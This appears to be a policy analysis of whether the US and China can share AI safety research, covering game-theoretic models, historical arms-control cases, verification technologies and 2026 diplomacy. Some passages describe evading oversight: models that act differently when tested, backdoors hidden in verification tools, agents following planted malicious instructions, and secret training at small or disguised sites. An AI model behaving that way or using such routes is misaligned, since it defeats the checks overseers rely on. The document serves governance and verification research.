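The table gives a rough judgement of each case. For the Biological Weapons Convention, *v* is the value of the other side's restraint and *c* is what a state loses by giving up the weapons.

| | Value to the receiver (*v*) | Cost to the sharer (*c*) | Sharer's own safety benefit (*e*) | Chance of noticing defection (*q*) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear locks** | Uncertain | Low | High | Not needed for the gift; low for use of the locks | Shared; influence unproven |
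| **Joint Verification Experiment** | High if both took part | Moderate | High | High | Treaty ratified in 1990 |
| **WANO** | High | Low with confidentiality | High | Moderate | Still operating |
| **Smallpox eradication** | High | Low | Very high | High for hidden cases, low for weapons work | Disease eradicated |
| **Biological Weapons Convention** | Low to Soviet leaders, judging by their conduct | High for the Soviet Union, low for the United States | Low | Low for 14 years | Violated on a large scale |

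The cases fit the models best on what each side would give up and gain. In all four successful cases, the sharers gave up little compared with what they gained from a safer rival or a safer world. In the fifth, Soviet leaders would have had to give up something they valued greatly, and would have gained little that they didn't already have.

The evidence on detection is weaker than it looks. The treaty that failed had the lowest chance of detection, but it also demanded the most from the side that cheated, so we can't tell from this case which factor mattered more. Adding inspections might not have produced compliance, because the Soviet Union might have refused to sign or hidden its work among dozens of civilian sites. Later events suggest that detection must be backed by a credible response, as the repeated-game models assume.

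The models explain the timing of cooperation least well. The United States could have saved money by backing smallpox eradication in 1958, and fallout from a reactor accident could have crossed borders long before Chernobyl. Cooperation began when a leader changed, when a disaster had just happened, or when a government wanted to repair its reputation. Scientists and officials who knew each other then kept it going. These influences are consistent with the models, because each can raise the value a government sees in cooperation, but an analyst who knew only *v*, *c*, *e* and *q* would have predicted several of these arrangements years too early.

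Five cases are too few to separate all these causes, and they are not a random sample. Historians write about cooperation that succeeded and cheating that someone exposed. Offers that governments turned down in private leave little trace, and an undiscovered violation looks like compliance. Someone making this comparison in early 1989 might well have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a success.

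The technologies also changed more slowly than AI does. The superpowers could take 16 years, from 1974 to 1990, to ratify a test-ban treaty because a limit set in kilotons did not go out of date. States ran the weapons programmes and most of the vaccination programmes, so a government that agreed to share usually owned what it was sharing. Much of the most advanced AI research, by contrast, is held by private companies. WANO is the only one of the five cases run by operators, and it has never had to ask those operators to help a competitor.

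## Technical assessments of what can be shared and checked

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that arms control relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. American engineers, for example, could measure a Soviet nuclear explosion with a cable. Smallpox inspectors could similarly count vaccination scars. No comparable measurement can show that an AI system will cause harm before it does. Governments considering a research exchange therefore need to know which results they can safely share and which promises a partner could check by other means.

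### Which research is least risky to share

In 2025, Bucknall and colleagues rated four areas of safety research on four risks. They chose areas where cooperation had already begun or had prominent supporters. The ratings are the 22 authors' judgements, based on game theory, past cooperation between rivals and the technical details of each area rather than on experiments.

Two of the risks concern AI capability. Joint research might make AI more powerful everywhere, which a state would dislike if it wanted those gains for itself, or it might help one rival catch up with the other. Cooperation might also expose secrets unrelated to AI. For example, two states studying how AI could attack digital infrastructure might have to describe their own infrastructure. Finally, a partner might use its access to do harm, perhaps by adding a backdoor (a secret means of access) to software that both sides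 use.

| | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Protocols** | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| **Verification methods** | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| **Evaluations** | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| **Infrastructure** | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

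Protocols are agreed procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident or rules for protecting model weights. They get the most favorable assessment because they mostly record what both sides already know. Their weakness is political, since governments and companies sometimes use standard-setting to promote their own interests.

Verification methods are also good candidates for cooperation, because they confirm a claim about a system without having to improve it. The two sides can limit what a check reveals. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly over each other's territory using only certified sensors with an agreed resolution. The main danger is that one state hides a backdoor in a jointly built tool and uses it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to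 find flaws.

Tests for weapons-related capabilities are harder to share. To judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, testers need specialist knowledge, and their questions and marking schemes can reveal some of it. A state that wants a dangerous capability could also use a good test to measure its progress. Techniques for getting the best performance from a model can be valuable too. For example, telling language models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and some developers later built the phrase into their products. Rivals could start by sharing tests for false or biased answers, or they could share the software that runs the tests and keep the sensitive questions to themselves.

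Bucknall and colleagues assessed only the risks of cooperation and left its benefits to later research. Their ratings therefore measure what the sender loses by sharing (*c*) more than what the research is worth to the receiver (*v*). Protocols may be safe to share partly because they contain little that the other side doesn't know. With a discount factor of 0.9, an exchange with *c* = 0.5 and *v* = 1 needs the same 11% chance of detection as one with *c* = 2 and *v* = 4. If *v* in the first exchange were only 0.6, the required chance would be 56%. Weapons tests could be easier to exchange than protocols if they are valuable enough to make up for the extra risk.

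### Results that a state withholds

A state that receives research from a competitor will want to know whether it is authentic and whether it is complete. Harack, Trager and colleagues find in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that authenticity is much easier to check. The receiving state can rerun an experiment, follow a proof, talk to the researchers or compare the findings with what its allies and intelligence services know. But it may never be able to tell whether the competitor has done other research in secret.

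A state could support a claim that it has shared all its research of a certain kind by providing several independent kinds of evidence, which would be harder to falsify consistently. It could also offer evidence if all that research took place in a few known facilities, with a limited staff and a reporting channel that the other state could examine. But companies and universities do AI safety research in many places, often with little equipment. It is also hard to show that incident reports are complete. Harack and colleagues cite the World Health Organization's rules on reporting disease outbreaks, which states have not consistently followed in major emergencies.

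Some doubts remain even when the receiving state can inspect everything it is given. The United States once considered giving Pakistan technology for controlling Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan feared that the technology would let the United States block their use, and no method available at the time could show whether it would. A government might have the same worry about AI safety software from a rival.

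The best evidence of withheld results would probably come from people. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six verification approaches in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, three of which rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. They consider whistleblower programmes fairly simple and ready to use, but nobody knows how well these would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are.

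*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests offering money to informants who expose secret projects that break a treaty against superintelligence, and asylum to them and their families. The payments are modelled on an American programme for reporting financial fraud, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A researcher might risk prison to expose such a project, but would have much less reason to take that risk over a paper on data filtering that was never shared.

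### Safeguards that a state does not apply

Suppose state A promised to filter weapons-related text out of its training data, and state B can question the finished model. If the model's answers explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, B knows that the filtering failed or never happened. Harmless answers or refusals are weaker evidence that A kept its promise, because A may have trained the model to refuse such questions without removing the knowledge, or may have shown B a different model from the one it uses.

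In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say that the two sides need to test the right model, protect each other's secrets and use tests that work. Confidential computing could help with the first two. A protected area of a chip runs only code that both sides have approved and releases only the result, so one side could load its model and the other its secret test questions without either seeing the other's material. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has this feature.

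A determined state might still break the protection. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop defeated one of Intel's security components in 2020, and that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and a competitor's protective technologies in 2024. Better chips also wouldn't fix ineffective tests. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and Scher concludes that test scores can show only that something needs further investigation.

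B could also check how A trained the model. Before training, A would compute a short string of characters, called a cryptographic commitment, from its data. The string doesn't reveal the data, but B would notice if A later substituted different data. After training, A would take the data and the model to a data centre that both sides had inspected and guarded. Computers there would confirm that the data matched the string, repeat random segments of the training to see whether they led to the same model, and search the data for forbidden text. B would learn only whether A had passed.

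This scheme still has gaps. Baker and colleagues warn that a state might fake training records that appear valid, so B would need further tests to catch them. Harack and colleagues think that work on a neutral data centre could start immediately, but they know of no public solution to some of the centre's security problems. They also consider having human judges settle cases that software can't. Judges who had seen the most sensitive material might have to live and work in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues admit would be unworkable in most cases.

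### Shared work that a state diverts

If one party learns a technique in a joint test and uses it to improve its own products, the other will probably never know. Harack and colleagues conclude that states can currently verify agreements to share knowledge only if the sender accepts the risk of misuse. They consider joint projects easier to verify, because participants can see what happens to the resources they contribute. Bucknall and colleagues similarly expect that a state secretly using a shared computing cluster to build more powerful AI would run some risk of its partners noticing.

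Larger secret training runs leave more evidence because they need more chips and electricity. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how small a data centre must be for outsiders to miss it. One with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. In one study of satellite images, a program found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four of the smaller ones. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and at 100, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

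The 10,000-chip limit relies on that single study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the limit only holds if nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state tries to disguise them.

Scher and Thiergart consider tracking chips more promising than searching for buildings because few companies can make the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three firms make the high-speed memory they need. Chips already in use are harder to trace. The research group Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work could account for many of the rest but would still leave about a million missing.

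It could also be possible to check where chips are. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a method that measures how long a chip takes to respond to trusted servers in known places. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick response shows that the chip is near the server. The paper suggests that the United States could use such methods now to enforce its export controls, which would test the methods for later agreements.

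Inspectors could immediately start counting chips and installing cameras at data centres that a state has declared. Checking what the chips are doing is harder. Network taps could record some of the data passing between chips, and power sensors could show whether the chips were using more electricity than the declared work required. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic where a data centre connects to the outside world, without relying on a processor that both sides trust.

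Such devices could be used for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues recommend using simple designs that both sides have examined and having inspectors take apart a random sample. Security features inside the AI chips would reveal the most about how a state uses them, but might require new chips. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how soon the monitoring devices could be ready. Harack and colleagues think governments could design, build and install some of them after several months of focused work, and could verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years. Scher and Thiergart say most of the tools they reviewed need years of research. Baker and colleagues expect states to find ways around chip-based and sensor-based checks until the technology improves substantially. Showing that a device can withstand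 a hostile government will probably take much longer than building it.

States that have a legal right to inspect each other may never use it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes letting any member demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its members a similar right to short-notice inspections, which the inspected state can't refuse, but Scher notes that no state has ever used it.

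| Defection | What could reveal it | When it could be ready | What the check exposes | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Withholding results** | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Now | Whatever the staff know | Secrets kept by a few loyal people |
| **Sending worthless results** | Rerunning them | Now, for many results | Little beyond the results | Better results that the state kept |
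| **Not applying a safeguard** | Testing the model | Now, given access; secure testing needs more work | The model and the test questions, unless protected | Models that behave differently in tests |
| **Not applying a safeguard** | Checking data and repeating parts of the training | After further research | Data and code, unless a neutral data centre protects them | Forged training records |
| **Diverting an idea** | Whistleblowers, intelligence | Now | Whatever the staff know | Most cases |
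| **Secret training at an undeclared site** | Satellite images, chip tracking | Partly now | Locations and owners of chips | Small or disguised sites |
| **Secret training at a declared site** | Inspectors, cameras, network taps, power sensors | Inspectors and cameras now; the rest after further work | Hardware, security systems and possibly data | Work disguised as something permitted |

### Promising only what a partner can check

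A promise to share all safety research would be the hardest kind to check. Two rival states could instead commit to specific actions, such as taking part in a joint test or providing a result the other side can reproduce.

Suppose that full sharing has *v* = 4 and *c* = 2, but B would notice only 5% of the times A held something back. The exchange fails because it needs an 11% chance of detection. A series of joint tests might have *v* = 1 and *c* = 0.7. It needs a 26% chance of detection, but B would almost always notice if A failed to turn up, so the exchange holds. Each state gains 0.3 a round, much less than the 2 it would gain from full sharing if that exchange held.

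According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), the international network of AI safety institutes published three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025, and the United States did not take part in the third. A state could also take part but make little effort, by sending inexperienced staff or contributing easy questions. The partners could reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand on the models, the number of questions and the scoring method.

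To share a reproducible result, one side might give the other a data-filtering method and say how much it should improve a small public model. The other side could then run the method and check the improvement. The same approach suits verification tools, because each side can try to break them before relying on them, much as American and Soviet scientists tested their instruments together in the Joint Verification Experiment.

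Cryptographic commitments could also help when one state has to reveal its test results before the other. Each state would first send the other a string that committed it to its results, so neither could change them after seeing the other's. A state could still refuse to reveal its results once it had received its partner's, but the partner would know at once.

This design leaves out some of the most useful information, such as newly discovered dangers and failed experiments. States can't schedule the discovery of a new danger, and B can't demand a report on an experiment it has never heard of. States could still share such findings voluntarily, but it would be unwise to make the rest of the exchange depend on them. If A reported nothing for a year, B couldn't tell whether A had found nothing or was hiding something.

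### If secret research keeps getting cheaper

Better software steadily reduces the computing power that a given AI system needs, so a site that is harmless today could be large enough for dangerous work later. Research can also need very little computing power. Scher cites an analysis by Barnett of the technical advances behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had needed the power of fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of the advances. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

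A secret laboratory that can run only small experiments would often be misled by them, because many ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one. Researchers need more computing power to find out which ideas matter. The state might also want to do the final training in its large, monitored data centres, where inspectors could look for unfamiliar methods. Neither argument applies to a safety result that is useful without large-scale testing, or to a state that has also hidden a large data centre.

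Scher also points out that perhaps only tens of thousands of people worldwide can advance the most capable AI, which gives investigators a limited group to watch and interview. This advantage will shrink as AI systems take over more of the research, since a secret project would need fewer employees who might report it. Inspectors could monitor AI systems much more closely than people without violating anyone's privacy, but they could not monitor systems they didn't know about.

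Harack and colleagues concluded that a few years of serious work could make rules on data centres verifiable, even assuming that software would improve quickly and developers could spread training across many small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten agree in part. They expect that tracking new chips and monitoring known ones would keep working as computing needs fall, because inspectors can follow each chip individually, but that finding hidden sites would become intractable. Their paper doesn't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

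An exchange built on checkable deliveries is less vulnerable to this trend, because B examines what A sends rather than searching for what A hides. Experiments that need little compute even help B, which can rerun an eight-chip experiment on a single server. But they also make it easier for B to discover the same things itself, which would make A's results worth less to B. The exchange would then need more reliable detection to continue.

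## What states share in practice

No rival states yet exchange AI safety research on these terms. The United States and China get most of each other's safety research from what researchers publish. Allied governments have tested models together, while the American and Chinese governments have mainly talked. Meetings are poor evidence of sharing, because officials can talk for years without handing over any results.

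### What researchers publish without an agreement

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2023* found that American and Chinese researchers wrote more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. They wrote about four times as many in 2021 as in 2010, though the number grew by only 2.1% from 2020 to 2021. The magazine WIRED found that 134 of the 4,497 papers at NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, had authors at both American and Chinese institutions in 2024, as did 141 of 5,290 in 2025, or about 3% each year.

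These figures cover all AI research. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory found that safety made up about 2% of that research between 2017 and 2022, and that Chinese institutions were less prominent in safety than in the rest of the field. If safety papers followed the NeurIPS pattern, about 3% would have authors in both countries, but the true share may be lower because fewer Chinese laboratories work on safety. Co-authorship figures also miss most of the sharing that happens through publication, such as when a researcher in Beijing reads an American paper and applies its method.

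Published model weights are more useful to a rival than a paper, because the rival can test the model itself. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's AI testing body, released its test results for several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It could download the models, so it needed nobody's permission in China. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. The published results could help DeepSeek's engineers fix the weakness, but the Commerce Department presented them as a reason not to rely on Chinese AI.

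Publishing is voluntary, so laboratories and governments can stop without breaking a commitment. They tend to withhold material such as test questions about weapons, results from unreleased models, and accidents that outsiders haven't noticed. An agreement between governments would add the most if it covered some of this material.

### Joint tests among allies

Government testing bodies formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them, and it took no part in the network's first three joint tests. Chinese institutions launched a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025. The network's members dropped "safety" from its name in December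 2025, and it is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The joint tests are real but cautious research. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had already published, for general knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages. The second covered more languages, and the third examined whether agents would leak sensitive information, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks. The United States did not take part in the third test, and the other members continued without it. Much of what the institutes learned was about measurement, since small differences in how each one set up a test could change a model's score. Sharing this knowledge helps governments compare results while disclosing very little.

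China takes part in the *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads and which governments commissioned at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025 and its second in February 2026, with an advisory panel of experts nominated by about 30 countries and by international organisations. The report reviews research that is already public, so a state can support it without revealing anything. It gives officials in rival states a common account of the evidence to argue from. However, TIME reported that the American government declined to back the second edition, which Britain, China and the European Union supported.

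Governments have also talked in larger groups. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes about six weeks in which the G7 invited the heads of leading AI companies to its summit in France, and the United Nations held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance for all 193 member states. Meanwhile, China prepared for its own conference in Shanghai, where it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, according to Asia Times (2026). These partnerships may spread safety practices, but they also give each rival its own group of partners, which makes a single exchange with both rivals less likely.

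### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch. The United States sent technical experts, China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the talks concentrated on military uses. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* attributes the difference to what each side wanted. Chinese officials saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once done, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risks. The delegations could hardly have exchanged a test method, because only the American one included people who could use it.

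That November, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Official talks on AI alone did not resume until September 2026, after President Trump and Xi had taken up the subject at a summit in Beijing in May. The two governments described the results of their 2026 meetings differently:

| | American account | Chinese account |
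|---|---|---|
| **Beijing, May** | A protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models | A dialogue on AI between the two governments |
| **Washington, September** | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and an incident channel | An "AI Dialogue" and an incident channel |
| **Before Shenzhen, November** | An expected exchange of best practices for testing models before release | Not in China's public summary |
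| **Shenzhen, November** | Human involvement in any major military decision that uses AI | A call by Xi for closer communication on AI safety risks and for human control |

In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would set up a protocol. He also said that keeping the American lead was "of utmost importance" and was the reason Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails at all, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. The Chinese foreign ministry said the leaders had held constructive exchanges and agreed to a dialogue, according to Zhu's *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (2026).

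The job then went to the two countries' trade negotiators. According to an analysis from Fudan University, this was practical because the trade teams already met often and reliably, and it would probably tilt the AI talks towards trade questions such as export controls. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met for the latest round in New York on 20 September. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). China's commerce ministry confirmed that the round had included the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026).

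Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the agreement on AI seventh among eight outcomes. The governments would create a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", meet again in November, and establish a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the White House's wording beside the Chinese version. The two are nearly the same, except that the White House used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and said both sides had agreed on the term. The Chinese version doesn't use it.

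Neither version commits anyone to share research, and governments can exchange views without exchanging methods. The nearest either government has come is Bessent's speech of 10 November, in which he said "we also expect to exchange best practices" for evaluating advanced models before their release, The Straits Times reported. This was one side's expectation, and "best practices" could mean anything from a general checklist to the tests themselves. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that China's public summary did not mention the subject. The omission isn't necessarily a refusal. A Tsinghua University commentary criticised Beijing for setting out no clear public agenda for the dialogue and leaving the United States to supply most of the proposals.

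Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). In the Chinese account, Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control (Xinhua, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). Bessent was more specific the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither account mentions test methods, and no official statement from May to November records an exchange of them. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a separate date for that month's session of the dialogue.

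So far, then, the American and Chinese governments have talked, agreed to warn each other, and announced no joint safety research.

### What an alert would contain

The incident channel comes closest to an exchange of information, but its terms are still vague. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted in September that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what a notice would include. By mid-November, Bessent had added only that either government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. According to EconoTimes, the public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what a government should do after receiving an alert.

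Older agreements are far more specific. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted in 1986 after Chernobyl, requires a state to report the accident's time, place and nature, its known or suspected cause, and details of the radioactive release. The United States and China are both parties to it. A useful notice about an escaped AI agent would presumably identify the system, the networks it had reached, whether it was still running, and how the other side could recognise and block it. Some of those details would also show a rival how capable the system was, which could speed up the AI race.

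In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for when an incident warrants a notice and a shared understanding of how to respond. One side could therefore still mistake a technical failure for an attack. Sun Chenghao, a Tsinghua researcher, told Lim and Kok that named contacts, emergency procedures and a way to classify incidents would help officials establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. He thinks the channel could work without deep trust because both sides need only admit that they share some vulnerabilities.

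Governments also depend on private companies to tell them about incidents, because companies run most of the systems likely to cause one. Companies may report late, as OpenAI did in Australia. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, considered the lack of private-sector involvement a key gap. The American and Chinese governments could promise each other quick alerts only if their own companies reported quickly to them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* similarly warns that a leaders' agreement produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise a response.

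### Pressures against sharing

Both governments were adding restrictions while their leaders discussed safety. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent told CNBC that Nvidia's second-tier H200 remained the best chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few because China was trying to build its own. AsiaOne reported that he called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using.

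Chinese commentators generally expected further curbs to push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times. Lim and Kok report that Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but objects to measures that could stop it from catching up. George Chen, a consultant they interviewed, said China saw the main problem as a "zero sum" American attitude.

Chip controls affect the sharing of safety research indirectly, since they don't prevent the United States and China from exchanging a data-filtering method. A government that is openly trying to slow its rival will find it harder to persuade that rival that a safety warning is sincere. China also has reason to ask for chips in return for cooperation, and supplying them would reduce the United States' lead.

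China's commerce ministry proposed its own export controls on 16 October. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. The draft exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases, and American export rules likewise leave out most published research. These exemptions protect open science, but they could also make it harder to share a method privately than to publish it, because a Chinese laboratory that wanted to send an unpublished method to American testers might need official approval if the method fell under a listed technology.

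The sharpest dispute concerns distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. On 8 September, three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. China called the accusation "groundless", Lim and Kok report. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had also defended distillation in talks in July, calling it a standard technique. In those talks, they disputed whether the practice is wrong rather than whether it happens. Distillation is common in the industry and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

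Joint testing resembles distillation in that both involve questioning a model and recording its answers, though testing is usually on a much smaller scale. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A joint test of 1,000 questions, each asked ten times, would produce 10,000 exchanges, less than a thousandth as many. The two sides could agree on a limit and count the questions. But a developer that believes a rival has already copied its models may still not want to give that rival's testers any access before release.

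### What a good record would prove

If the incident channel opens and neither government ever breaks the agreement, that would be weak evidence that the agreement changed their behavior. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, argues that states mostly sign treaties that require little they wouldn't have done anyway. The paper was a reply to scholars who had noticed that states keep most of their treaties even though members rarely punish violations, and had concluded that enforcement matters little.

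The "depth" of an agreement is the amount of change it requires. A deeper agreement can bring larger gains, but it gives each member more to gain by cheating, so it needs a stronger threat of punishment. High compliance with little enforcement may therefore mean only that an agreement is shallow.

The sharing model can illustrate the argument. Let *d* be how much research each state promises to share in a round. The value to the receiver grows in proportion, so *v* = 4*d*. The cost grows faster, with *c* = *d*², because a state would give up its least sensitive results first. With a discount factor of 0.7, as for a state that sees a 30% chance of the race ending within the year, the figures are:

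| Research promised (*d*) | Value received (*v*) | Cost (*c*) | Gain to each state per round | Detection needed (*q*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| **0.5** | 2 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.06 |
| **1** | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.14 |
| **2** | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0.43 |

If each state notices only 5% of defections, just the first of these agreements holds. Both states would comply with it in every round, but each would gain only about a tenth of what the deepest agreement offers. An observer could not tell from this record of perfect compliance whether they could sustain a more demanding agreement.

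The incident channel's published terms provide for even less sharing. The two governments agreed to establish the channel, but neither has publicly promised to report any particular event, so either could send no alerts without breaking a public commitment.

Shallow agreements can still be valuable. If an American agent breaks into a Chinese network and Chinese officials notice, Washington has every reason to use the channel to explain at once that the intrusion was an accident, because a mistaken retaliation would hurt Americans too. Keeping the agreement then requires almost no sacrifice and might prevent a war. The criticism by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom is much stronger when the other side hasn't noticed, because reporting the accident would expose a weakness that the sender could have kept secret. Such a report would be the best evidence that the channel had changed a government's behaviour.

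Defenders of small steps reply that shallow agreements can grow deeper. Brookings fellow Kyle Chan suggested starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal no sensitive details, according to EconoTimes, though he warned that distrust could hold back even these. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Regular contact would show each side whom to call, how quickly the other answers, and which of its statements turn out to be true, all of which the models assume is already known.

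The ozone treaties are some evidence that cooperation on research can lead to binding limits. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, states agreed to cooperate on research and exchange information about the ozone layer, but accepted no specific cuts in the chemicals destroying it. Two years later they agreed on cuts in the Montreal Protocol, which they then tightened several times. It's hard to know how much the Vienna Convention contributed. Scientists also reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, and the United States stood to gain so much from cuts that it might have supported them anyway.

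The two countries' own history is less encouraging. After American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Lim and Kok cite this as an example of the patchy record of earlier direct lines. The Geneva meeting of 2024 didn't lead to regular technical work either. Small steps seem unlikely to build trust unless they give each side repeated chances to see whether the other keeps its promises.

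Regular drills could provide some of those chances. American and Soviet operators tested their hotline every hour by sending each other harmless messages, so each side would notice if the other stopped answering. The United States and China could agree to practise alerts about invented incidents, with a deadline for replies and a fixed list of details to include. The drills would reveal no secrets, a missed reply would be easy to notice, and the results could help the two sides decide what to ask of each other next. However, drills would not show whether either government would report a real accident that its rival had missed.
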